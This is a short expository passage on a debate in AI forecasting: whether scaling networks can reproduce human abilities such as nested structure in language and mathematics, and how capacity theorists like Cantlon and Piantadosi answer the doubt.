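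In debates about the future of AI, some forecasters believe that the human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain, which would suggest that scaling up artificial networks could also produce human abilities. Others doubt this because animals seem to handle little or no nesting, so language and mathematics may have required something qualitatively new. Their argument holds only if animals fail for reasons other than limited memory and slow learning, and if people have a general procedure for nesting rather than just practice with a few levels. It applies to AI only if larger networks also cannot learn that procedure. Capacity theorists such as Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that greater capacity alone can produce a seemingly new ability, because an animal can discover a pattern only once enough of it fits in memory.
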